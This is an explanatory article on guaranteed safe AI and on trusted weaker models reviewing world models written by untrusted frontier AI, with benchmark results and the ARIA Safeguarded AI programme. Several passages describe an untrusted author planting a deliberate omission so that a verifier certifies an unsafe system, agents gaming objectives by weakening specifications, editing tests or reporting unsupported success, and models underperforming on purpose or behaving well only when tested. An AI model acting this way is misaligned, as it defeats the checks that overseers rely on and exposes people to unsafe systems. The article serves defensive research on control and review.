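# Trusted weaker models as reviewers of world models written by untrusted frontier AI

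## What are guaranteed safe AI, world models and trusted reviewers?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim for a quantitative guarantee, such as a mathematical proof, that an AI system will behave acceptably. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced and defined the term. Any such guarantee refers to a world model, which is a mathematical or executable description that predicts the effects of the AI system's actions. In complicated environments, a frontier AI (one of the most capable systems of its time) may be the only practical author of the world model, but its developers may not be sure that it is working in their interest. One proposal is that the developers use a weaker AI model, which they trust, to review or edit the world model before anyone relies on a proof about it.

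### The three components

Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them. Tests can uncover failures, but passing them doesn't show how a system will behave on untested inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They argue that safety-critical systems need a positive case for their safety, as bridges and aircraft do, and they build this case from three components.

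The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the best case, it produces a proof certificate, a finished proof that a small program can check. If no proof is feasible, the guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that converges as computing time grows.

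Without a world model, a verifier could still prove properties of the system's outputs, for instance that a controller never issues two conflicting commands. But harm happens outside the system, so a proof about harm needs a description of the world outside it.

In a small invented example, an AI controller operates the drain valve of a 100-litre water tank. In the world model, between 0 and 4 litres flow in each minute, and an open valve lets out 6. The specification requires that the level never exceed 100 litres. The controller opens the valve when the level is above 90 litres and otherwise closes it. The proof considers both cases. If the level is at or below 90, it can reach at most 94 in the next minute. If the level is above 90, the valve is open and the level falls by at least 2 litres. A tank that starts at or below 94 litres therefore never rises above 94, which satisfies the specification.

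Now suppose that a storm can push 9 litres into the real tank in a minute. A level of 90 becomes 99 after one minute and, with the valve open, 102 after the next. The tank overflows although every line of the proof is correct. It can also overflow if leaves block the drain, a possibility that the world model leaves out altogether. (A wrong number and a missing mechanism are only two of the faults that world models can have.)

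Dalrymple and colleagues try to solve this problem in the definition itself, by requiring the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them. A sound over-approximation is a coarser model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. For the tank, it might allow any inflow up to 10 litres a minute. If the real inflow never exceeds 10, a proof from the coarser model holds for the real tank too. But the old valve is no longer enough for the proof, so engineers have to fit one that drains at least 10 litres a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, with a world model that lists a set of things people might do and a verifier that has to establish safety for each of them.

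Any remaining error in the world model carries over into the guarantee, and the paper bounds its effect. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a proof of safety over those steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tank goes through 1,440 one-minute steps in a day, so the bound for a day is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, 87% if it is one in ten thousand, and 24% if it is one in a thousand.

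The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world model, not from the proof. Average accuracy in ordinary conditions is poor evidence for it, particularly if someone with an interest in the outcome chose where the errors lie. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, draws the related conclusion that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors in observation, memory, dynamics or evaluation can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

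Proofs about software also depend on assumptions. In August 2026, Proofcraft completed a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, isolates the applications running on it on one family of processors. The announcement (Proofcraft, 2026) points to a list of the assumptions under which the proof holds. Such assumptions matter in practice because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

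### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would deliver if everything went well.

| Level | World model | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the system's design | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its training |
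| 2 | A machine-learned generative model of probabilistic causal models | Tests of whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly with machine learning's help | A full audit by human domain experts |
| 4 | Models of real-world phenomena | A formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
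| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | No assumption about the world |

Neither end of the scale has a world model, because at Level 0 nobody has written the assumptions down and at Level 5 the proof needs none. Level 5 is impossible for the tank, since in some possible worlds more rain falls than any valve can drain. A Level 1 simulator might predict the tank's water level very well, but an engineer could not tell from inspecting it what it assumes about storms.

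At Level 4, a "sound abstraction" relates a detailed description of a system to a coarse one. The detailed description consists of physical states and the law by which they change. The coarse description has its own states and law, and a relation links each detailed state to the coarse states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if, whenever a detailed state changes by one step under the physical law, the coarse law allows every coarse description of the result, given the coarse description of the starting state. Proving this for anything large takes an enormous amount of computation, which the paper names as one of the main obstacles. A single system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and much weaker ones of the people around it.

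The paper considers having large language models write world models as probabilistic programs, which make random choices and so define a probability for each outcome. It places these models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 on the scale, "depending on the extent to which the resulting model is audited". The same code could be at Level 2 when an AI writes it and at Level 3 after a thorough audit, because these levels differ mostly in how much is known about the model.

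Level 3, as written, requires human domain experts, so a review by another AI model would not satisfy it, however good the review was. An AI review could still do some of the experts' work or help them decide where to look. Whether it could ever replace them depends on how many faults it catches.

### Why a frontier AI might write the world model

People have written adequate world models by hand where the environment is known or controllable. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers, self-driving cars, and scientists' simulators of epidemics and particle physics. They doubt that hand-written models will be enough for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. A model of an economy requires expertise in more fields than any one team has, and it needs revision as the economy changes. Language models can do most of that work. Dalrymple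 and colleagues also expect the programs that language models write to be fairly readable, because language models learned from human-written code.

Speed has become a second reason. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's thesis from May 2026, Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Ammann cites Claude Opus 4.6, which reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Ammann adds that the ability to check such software has not kept pace.

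Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in part, that the most worrying AI systems are the ones that could carry out complicated plans very reliably, and that if such systems are possible, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the systems best placed to write the world model are the ones the proof is supposed to guard against.

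Researchers already generate world models in this way on a small scale. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model writes a code world model, which is a program that computes the next state from the current state and an action. Before the program is used, it must pass syntax checks and trial runs in a sandbox, and satisfy declared invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. Criticism from a second model is optional. The tank model with its inflow of 4 litres could pass all the compulsory checks, because it is valid code, it runs, and it can satisfy every invariant its writer thought to declare.

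An untrusted writer could exploit this. Suppose the AI writing the world model is trying to make the tank overflow. It can enter a maximum inflow of 4 instead of 9, and a verifier that works correctly will then certify the tank as safe, with no need for a forged proof. An honest writer with poor rainfall data could produce the same file, so the text of the model may not show whether the error was deliberate.

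*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents write all the code, proofs and theories. It assumes that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective. According to the paper, a gaming agent might weaken a specification until it is trivial, insert commands that skip the proof, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker, or report a success that no check supports. Strict checkers guard against many of these tactics. Humans review the specification, and the software then rejects any change an agent tries to make to it. The researchers acknowledge that a wrong specification can also be frozen this way. They look for errors by review and testing, but they cannot prove that none remain. A world model has the same problem because it is also a premise of the proof.

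### Author, reviewer and what makes a model trusted

The author is the untrusted frontier AI that writes the world model, and the reviewer is the weaker, trusted model that examines it. A separate verifier reasons from the world model on the assumption that it is correct, and the reviewer checks whether that assumption is justified.

A trusted model is one whose developers are confident that it is not working against them. They lack that confidence in an untrusted model, though it may be well behaved. The label reflects what the developers have good reason to believe about the model's aims, not its competence, so a trusted model can still be wrong, careless or ignorant.

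Researchers have proposed using trusted models in two main ways. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model inspects an untrusted model's work and flags what looks suspicious. In trusted editing, a trusted model changes an untrusted model's work before anyone uses it.

It is easier to be confident in a model's aims when the model is weak, partly because tests are more informative. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only then, and a less capable system is less likely to manage this. A weak model can also do less damage if the confidence is misplaced. Dalrymple and colleagues use similar reasoning when they suggest training AI systems that fall short of human-level general intelligence to do near-expert proof work. These systems would interact only with a theorem prover and train only on mathematics and computer science, so that they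 learned little about the outside world and had little scope for seeking power.

That last restriction would make a system useless as a reviewer of world models. A system trained only on mathematics can confirm that the tank proof follows from an inflow of 4 litres, but it can't judge whether 4 litres is realistic, because that requires knowing about storms and blocked drains. Developers who want a reviewer with this knowledge therefore give up one of the safeguards that a pure proof assistant allows, and have to base their trust on the reviewer's limited capability and on testing.

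Trusted models tend to be weaker for practical reasons, and this could change. If developers could establish that a frontier model was trustworthy, they could rely on it to write the world model, and review would mostly be needed just to catch ordinary mistakes. Until then, the reviewer will usually be less capable than the model whose work it judges, and might not have been able to produce that work itself. Evidence on how well such review works for world models is mostly indirect. It comes from the validation of AI-written simulators, studies of AI models that check answers, research on scalable oversight (how weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems), and statistical methods for testing models.

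### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, backs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI that grew out of the same ideas. Its first director was David "davidad" Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original aim of building a "gatekeeper" AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. World models would serve as the "root of trust", so teams of humans would have to audit them. AI "copilots" at or near human level would help write the models under the supervision of domain experts. The programme had three areas: languages and tools, machine learning, and applications.

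ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April of that year, offered a single award of £18 million for the machine-learning area and listed "World-modelling ML" as the first of four objectives. The world models were to be open to human audit, agree with current science and predict the effects of any relevant intervention. AI systems at or below human level would help the experts with the world model and the specification. A highly advanced system, "unsafe to deploy directly", would work inside a secure box and produce only solutions and proof certificates. It would therefore have no part in writing the world model or the specification, which are the premises of its proofs. This separation is lost when an untrusted frontier system writes the premises and a weaker one reviews them, because the reviewer then has to find any errors in the stronger system's work.

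ARIA dropped the machine-learning track before making the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the track was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default", and the selection would probably have ended without a winner.

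Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. The May 2026 thesis redirects the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also replaces the hope of timely international agreement on gatekeepers with the aim of making society more resilient. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit carefully. World models are among those assumptions. Under the thesis, humans and AI would write them together, and auditing tools would expose hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. The plan assumes that AI agents can speed up this work without being trusted blindly. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

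Ammann's thesis also makes cybersecurity the initial focus of the programme's applications. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, reports that ARIA has funded eight projects in that field and cancelled a planned call for cyber-physical applications, such as power grids or factories. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a further, rolling call for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and says the latest applicants will be told the outcome on 30 November 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

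The world-model problem is smaller in cybersecurity. In Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch of how to verify translated computer code, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. A person can often read all of that, but could hardly do the same with a model of a national economy. Work on broader world models continues at an earlier stage. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the theory teams' task is to define languages in which humans "and, later, AI systems" can write them. HASH, a start-up that led an ARIA-funded project on drug supply chains, is still investing in machine learning for world models. In its *Safeguarded AI* post, HASH acknowledges that the new thesis has stepped back from that work but maintains that the question still matters.

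## What goes wrong in world models written by AI?

Four kinds of fault in a world model can undermine a safety proof. Each could occur in the model of the water tank:

- A gap is a part of the world that matters to the safety specification and is absent from the world model. If leaves can block the real drain and the drain in the model never blocks, that is a gap.
- An underfit regime is a range of conditions in which the world model predicts badly although it does well on average. The tank model might be accurate on ordinary days and wrong in storms.
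- An implausible simplification is an assumption that makes the world model simpler and that the evidence does not support, for instance that rain falls at the same rate all year.
- Invented structure is a state, action or rule with no basis in the real system, such as an overflow pipe that nobody built.

The kinds overlap, since one fault can cause another. If the author assumes steady rain, storms become an underfit regime.

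### Faults in programs that run

Language models can already write simulators of business processes, which people then use to answer what-if questions. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz et al., 2026) examined 62 such programs written by two Claude models. One program simulated loan applications and assumed that filling in the form always takes one day, ignoring the duration given for each case. Every applicant in the records had taken exactly one day, so the program reproduced every recorded outcome and got a perfect score on the usual acceptance check. But when it was asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, it gave an answer that was a full day late.

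Programs can also underfit the same loan process. For one question, they had to predict when a certain case would end if the odds at a decision point were changed to 30:70. Six programs that had reproduced the history all gave the recorded time, 47,253 seconds, but the correct answer was 207,014 seconds. The odds had never varied in the records, so a program could ignore them and still match. Overall, the 62 programs gave 277 wrong answers, or 4.4% of all answers, and 207 of these came from programs that had reproduced the relevant history exactly.

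*Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*, an article from SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers, describes a formal model that both invented behavior and left real behavior out. Claude Sonnet wrote the model to represent ZooKeeper, software that coordinates groups of servers. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. The model kept the old votes too, so it contained vote counts that never occur in the real system. When a real server receives a message from a later voting round, it advances its own round counter and then processes the message. The model blocked that step, so it lacked states that real servers pass through in every election. The article attributes both faults to textbook patterns. Claude had earlier done something similar with Etcd, another coordination system. Its model closely resembled the one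 in the appendix of the research paper on Etcd's underlying algorithm and had little to do with Etcd's own code.

AI-written world models sometimes keep simplifications that the data contradict. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write world models from samples of movement in which a special rule applied inside a disc or a square. In 156 attempts where the samples included the special rule, no program recovered the region. Most often, the programs used a threshold on a single coordinate instead. On easier one-dimensional tasks, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts, but four of the failed programs contained an invented stop that their samples could not rule out.

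How often such faults occur depends heavily on the task and the AI that wrote the model. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) gave language models full descriptions of machines, with masses and dimensions, and compared the resulting simulations with experts' versions. The strongest language model succeeded on 91.4% of the tasks with rigid parts, but flexible parts were considerably harder. In the SIGOPS article, the latest leading language models score close to 100% for syntax but average about 46% for agreement with the recorded steps of the real systems.

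These averages go out of date quickly. The same team has since built Specula, an agent specialised in this kind of modelling, which gets full marks on the current tasks. But even full marks cover only the steps that appear in the recordings. In one run, the recordings never included a certain lock operation, so that part of the model was not tested.

### A benchmark of 44 scenarios

In all of these studies, the researchers knew the right answer or had a real system to compare with. A world model for guaranteed safe AI would often describe a situation for which nobody has a correct model. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) studied both cases in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They wrote 44 scenarios: 10 toy environments (used only to test the scoring method), 9 simple games, 11 situations involving such things as scarce resources or conflicting interests,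 and 14 in which local culture matters.

For the other scenarios, five language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash) turned the text into a partially observable stochastic game. This is a world model that sets out the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each next state, and what each player can observe. The results cover 410 first attempts.

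The evaluation had three levels. The first was mechanical and checked whether the world model runs, its probabilities add up to one, and its states are reachable. The second compared its structure with a reference, which was a complete model written by the researchers for the games and a set of expected features for the open-ended scenarios. The third was about meaning and checked whether the world model includes what the scenario requires without adding unsupported assumptions.

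Each language model attempted each of the nine games three times, which gave 135 world models. Of these, 134 passed the mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the mean structural F1 score was 0.366.

F1 combines two measures. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference justifies. F1 is their harmonic mean:

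F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

Suppose a reference has 10 transitions and a generated model has 20, 8 of which match the reference. Coverage is then 0.8, precision is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53. Djaffal and colleagues' comparison ignores differences in naming and order, and follows each game for its first three moves. The average of 0.366 combines 28 exact matches, which score 1, with the rest, which average about 0.20.

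Precision was lower than coverage for all five language models, so the researchers conclude that the main error was adding structure that the games don't have. Claude Opus 5 is the clearest case. All 27 of its world models ran, but it had the lowest mean F1, at 0.171, with a precision of 0.142. One game has two bid levels, and its instructions ruled out invented amounts, but Claude's version had four levels and 101 states. The extra bids change which strategies the players can coordinate on, so a planner using this world model would be solving a different game.

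That conclusion depends partly on the scoring method. On the stricter of two measures, coverage was also low, between 0.31 and 0.56, so the generated models missed a lot of the reference structure as well as adding a lot of their own. Djaffal and colleagues also report a looser comparison, which matches features of the generated and reference models as an unordered collection. On that measure, coverage rises to between 0.78 and 0.94, Claude's F1 rises from 0.17 to 0.52, and added structure is clearly the main error.

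### When a different structure is not a fault

Two people could model the same tank differently without either being wrong. One might use a single state for "raining", while the other uses separate states for light and heavy rain. The scoring method penalises such differences from the reference model. In one toy environment, a hand-written model that missed almost nothing scored only 0.68 because it branched more finely than the reference.

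The games seem to have the same problem. Mean F1 was 0.095 on one game and 0.634 on another, a wider gap than between the best and worst language models. Djaffal and colleagues say that when five separate language models all depart from the reference on the same game, the most likely explanation is that the game has several reasonable formalisations. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work with text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise note that an action in such settings rarely has a single correct outcome.

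*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind the SIGOPS article, compares behaviour instead of structure. It records what a real program does and checks whether the formal model can do the same, accepting finer detail as long as the behaviour agrees. But this requires a running system to record, and there may be none for an untried policy or a disaster that has not happened.

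For a safety proof, it also matters which way the structure differs, but F1 treats all additions alike. If the specification requires that a tank never overflow, invented storms make the proof harder, but as long as the model still includes all the real weather, it is a sound over-approximation and the proof holds. An invented overflow pipe, however, can make the proof succeed when it should fail. If the specification instead requires that something always remain possible, such as an operator opening the valve by hand, any invented option is dangerous, because the proof may rely on a hand valve that does not exist.

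The main error in the open-ended situations was omission. On nine of these scenarios, 104 of 135 world models passed the mechanical audit. Four of the five language models had high precision (0.77 to 0.86) and low coverage (0.21 to 0.38), so most of what they included had support, but they left out much of what the researchers expected. Claude was again the exception, with coverage of 0.72 and precision of 0.45. A world model is of little use for comparing an AI system's options if no player has a choice between actions, and only one of 11 valid world models from GPT-5.6 Sol gave any player such a choice, compared with all 11 from Claude.

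The cultural scenarios suggest that assumptions can enter a world model without being stated. In one scenario, a robot handles an anonymous complaint about a manager. Llama's world model had a two-step path from analysing the evidence to taking action when the setting was given as India, but a chain of 16 states when the setting was labelled as Native American in the United States. The researchers drew only one sample per condition, with random variation switched on, so chance may account for some of the difference.

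The third level of evaluation is the weakest part of the study. Djaffal and colleagues planned for people to read each scenario and label features as "must include", "plausible" or "must not include", but had not yet done so. They used automated checklists instead, and all 135 game models passed, including the one with the invented bids. Nobody has therefore established which differences are mistakes, and the researchers did not measure whether the differences would change a plan or a safety conclusion. The study is good evidence that a world model can run without being faithful, but it does not give a rate of harmful faults.

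### What automatic acceptance checks miss

Mechanical checks are attractive because they need no reference. The procedure in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* is a good example of how much they can do. Six of the paper's eleven authors, including lead author James Schwoebel, work at Quome, which develops the OpenWorld software the paper evaluates, so they have an interest in the results.

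A person declares the variables, actions and invariants, and writes the rules in plain language. A language model then writes the program that computes each next state. The software accepts the program if it parses, runs in a sandbox and satisfies the invariants on a set of test states. A second language model may also review the program against the rules.

One test world is a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. Shipping a feature adds one unit of debt, and the number of bugs then rises by a quarter of the debt, rounded down. A program that left out the rule about bugs could pass, just as the tank model with the wrong inflow could.

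The researchers report that the checks raised accuracy on test questions by 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with accepting programs without checking them. But when a weak language model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, although each was wrong on at least one branch of the rules.

A small experiment with eight attempts per condition suggests how this happens. With one try each, 62% of the weak model's programs passed the checks, and those that passed answered 62% of the test questions correctly. With up to four tries and feedback from the checks, every program passed, and accuracy was 65%. The feedback helped the weak model write programs that passed, but those programs were only slightly more accurate.

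A model with 7 billion parameters did much better on simple worlds, but its accuracy fell from 100% with four interacting rules to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. Frontier models are far more capable than either, so they would make fewer such mistakes and would also satisfy the checks more easily.

Comparing several versions can reveal more errors. When the researchers took 30 programs and treated the majority answer as correct, disagreement with the majority exposed every error in 900 comparisons, with no false alarms. They warn that this method fails if every version contains the same misreading of an ambiguous rule. It would also fail if one untrusted author wrote all the versions and left the same thing out of each.

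### Honest and deliberate omissions

An untrusted author could pass off a deliberate omission as an honest one, because honest authors also leave things out. Some honest omissions are unavoidable. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) proves that no learner, however capable, can identify a rule from data in which the rule never appears. For example, a tank record from a year without storms fits a world with storms and a world without them equally well. The language models in the paper's rare-rule experiment often missed the rule even when it was in the data, so leaving out a rule that appears in the data is not proof of bad intent either.

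In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, language models had to infer the program behind the software team's state changes from examples, without seeing the written rules. A model with 30 billion parameters reproduced about 90% of the examples but answered only 33% of the test questions correctly, compared with 43% for a model with 7 billion. The examples came from random actions, which seldom built up enough debt to reveal the rule about bugs, so they lacked information that a larger model could not supply.

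A frontier model has also learned from its training that storms happen and that leaves block drains, whether or not the records mention them. Omitting storms is therefore more suspicious in its work than in a weaker model's. But the ZooKeeper case shows that a language model can have the actual code available and still fall back on a textbook pattern. Experiments have also shown that language models can underperform on purpose, so a capable model could imitate a weaker model's mistakes.

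A single common omission is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose that honest authors forget blocked drains 30% of the time and that a saboteur would always leave them out. Finding the omission multiplies the odds of sabotage by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which would raise a reviewer's estimate of the chance of sabotage from 1% to about 3%. An omission that honest authors make only 1% of the time would multiply the odds by 100, so a careful saboteur would choose a common one.

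A pattern of errors is not much better as evidence of dishonesty. Suppose a reviewer finds five errors and all of them make the tank look safer. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, this would happen about 3% of the time. But honest omissions tend to be of hazards, which are easy to overlook. If 90% of honest omissions make the tank look safer, all five would do so 59% of the time. To interpret the pattern, the reviewer would need to know how honest authors of similar ability err on similar tasks, and that record may not exist for a new frontier model.

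### Judging intent or judging the effect

A reviewer could try to judge the author's intent, or ignore intent and check only whether a fault changes the safety conclusion.

Judging whether a fault is deliberate can help because intent bears on faults the reviewer has not found. A deliberate error about evaporation in the tank model, even a harmless one, suggests that there are others where the reviewer is unlikely to look, so it is sensible to discard the whole model, whereas an honest mistake is weak evidence about the rest of it. Deliberate faults may also be harder to catch than the honest mistakes developers use to measure reviewers. But a reviewer can seldom infer intent from the text of a world model, and this is especially hard when the reviewer is weaker than the author.

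The reviewer can avoid this difficulty by correcting the fault and running the verifier again to see the effect. If the reviewer adds evaporation to the tank model, the water level can only be lower, so the proof still holds. If it adds a blocked drain, the proof fails and the engineers have to address the problem. The procedure is the same for honest and deliberate faults because the tank overflows in either case.

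It is hard to tell, without rerunning anything, whether a simulator's errors make its recommendation wrong. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen language models on this in *SIRIS*. They altered a simulator of servers in seven ways and built 29 pairs of problems in which the language model had to choose the best of several designs. In both problems of a pair, the alteration changed the simulator's predictions and the simulator recommended the same design, but the recommendation was right in only one of them. A language model that always followed the simulator would therefore score 50%.

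GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly as well as they did with an unaltered simulator. The other eleven models scored closer to 50%, including GPT-6 Sol at 66% and Grok 4.7 at 67%. Models that identified the flaw did not always make the right choice, and even the strongest models sometimes rejected sound recommendations. Hwang and colleagues also asked the models to look again, which helped the strongest ones recover valid choices but led several others to make new errors.

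This is discouraging for a reviewer weaker than frontier models, though the test was harder than it needs to be in practice. The language models could read the simulator's files but could not repair the simulator and rerun it. A reviewer with a working verifier can use it for that step.

The harder limitation is that a reviewer can only test the effect of faults it has thought of. Each result also applies only to the specification and conditions tested. When Abdul-Muumin and colleagues added one worker to a pool in their loan and pharmacy processes, 47.1% of the existing programs' answers were wrong. A fault that made no difference under the old rules can matter under new ones, so the reviewer has to repeat the test whenever the specification or conditions change.

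A fault's effect is a better basis than suspected intent for deciding whether to accept a particular world model, because the proof depends on what the model contains, not on the motives of the AI that wrote it. Suspicion about intent is more useful for deciding how hard to keep looking and whether to give the same AI the next job, though neither effect nor intent helps with a fault the reviewer never notices.

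## Can a reviewer find faults in a model it could not have written?

A reviewer may be able to find faults in a world model it could not have written. For instance, it can refute the model of the water tank without any skill in hydraulics. The model allows at most 4 litres to flow in per minute, so a single minute in the records with an inflow of 9 litres is enough to refute it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rely on a similar asymmetry between producing and checking. They compare discovering an algorithm and a proof that it meets its specification to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking the proof to confirming that the needle is a needle. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, so people need to understand only those lines, however complicated the system and its proof are. But the proof assumes that the world model is correct, and it is less clear that checking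 a world model is easier than writing one.

### Refuting a model and confirming it

Let W be the set of real-world mechanisms that could affect whether the specification holds, and M the set of mechanisms in the world model. The world model has no gaps if W ⊆ M, meaning that everything in W is also in M. A reviewer can refute this claim by finding one member of W outside M, such as leaves in the drain. To confirm it, the reviewer would have to check every member of W, and nobody has a complete list of them.

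Computer scientists use the word "witness" for a short piece of evidence that settles a claim. The leaves are a witness that something is missing, but no similarly short piece of evidence shows that nothing is missing.

In mathematics, a claim about infinitely many cases can have a short proof. For example, one line proves that no whole number greater than 6 divides both 84 and 30: 3 × 30 − 84 = 6, so any number that divides both must also divide 6. This works because mathematicians have defined whole numbers and division exactly, but there is no such definition of everything that can happen to a tank.

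A counterexample can also be hard to find even if it is easy to confirm. Suppose a world model contains 20 yes-or-no conditions and is wrong for only one combination of them. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, so a reviewer that tries 1,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of hitting the faulty one. Statistical tests can direct the search better than chance, but the fault is still hard to find, and an author that planted it knows where it is. Easy confirmation therefore helps the reviewer most once somebody has pointed to a specific fault.

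### What a proof checker certifies

A recent proof shows that a checker can verify work far beyond its own abilities. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

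A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checking program, con-leche, accepted the full 61.6-gigabyte proof in only 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

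Such a program can check the proof without any insight into prime numbers, because it only confirms that each step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. This proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean does this checking in a small part of its code called the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have rewritten its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

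Some of the precautions would suit work by an untrusted author. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. They also put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

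People still had to read the statement itself. It takes one line in Lean, which means that wherever the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers and the excluded point 1, the real part of the input is ½. That line depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts had also vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed, so Claude had to prove a statement that people had already written and examined.

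A small slip in a formal statement can change its meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once, but other statements are much longer. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Checking that Axiom's code states the theorem correctly would mean reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully.

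Even a precise statement that experts have read for decades may not capture what they care about. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced an AI-generated proof, with a version in Lean, that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down in finite time. The official problem, written in 2000, allows an external force to act on the fluid, and the AI's proof uses a highly contrived one. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that most experts were interested in the case without a force. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work in that case.

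### Why no theorem connects the model to the world

People would most like to prove that the world model of the tank matches the world, meaning that for every real state and every action, the model allows the real next state. To check this, a proof checker would need a definition of "the real next state", and any definition it could use would be another model. Engineers might prove that the tank model agrees with a finer model of pipes and weather, but they would then have to justify the finer model.

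The Level 4 world models that Dalrymple and colleagues describe end this regress at the laws of physics, which scientists have tested extremely well. Those laws don't determine where the trees stand or how often anyone clears the drain, so someone has to go and check.

A theorem about a model can be true even where the model does not describe the world accurately. The fluid equations, which underlie models for weather forecasting and aircraft design, are an example. When they break down, they predict that part of the fluid moves infinitely fast, which cannot happen in nature. A proof of breakdown means that a fluid, which consists of separate particles, cannot always be treated as one continuous substance. It does not change how water moves in a pipe, as Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains.

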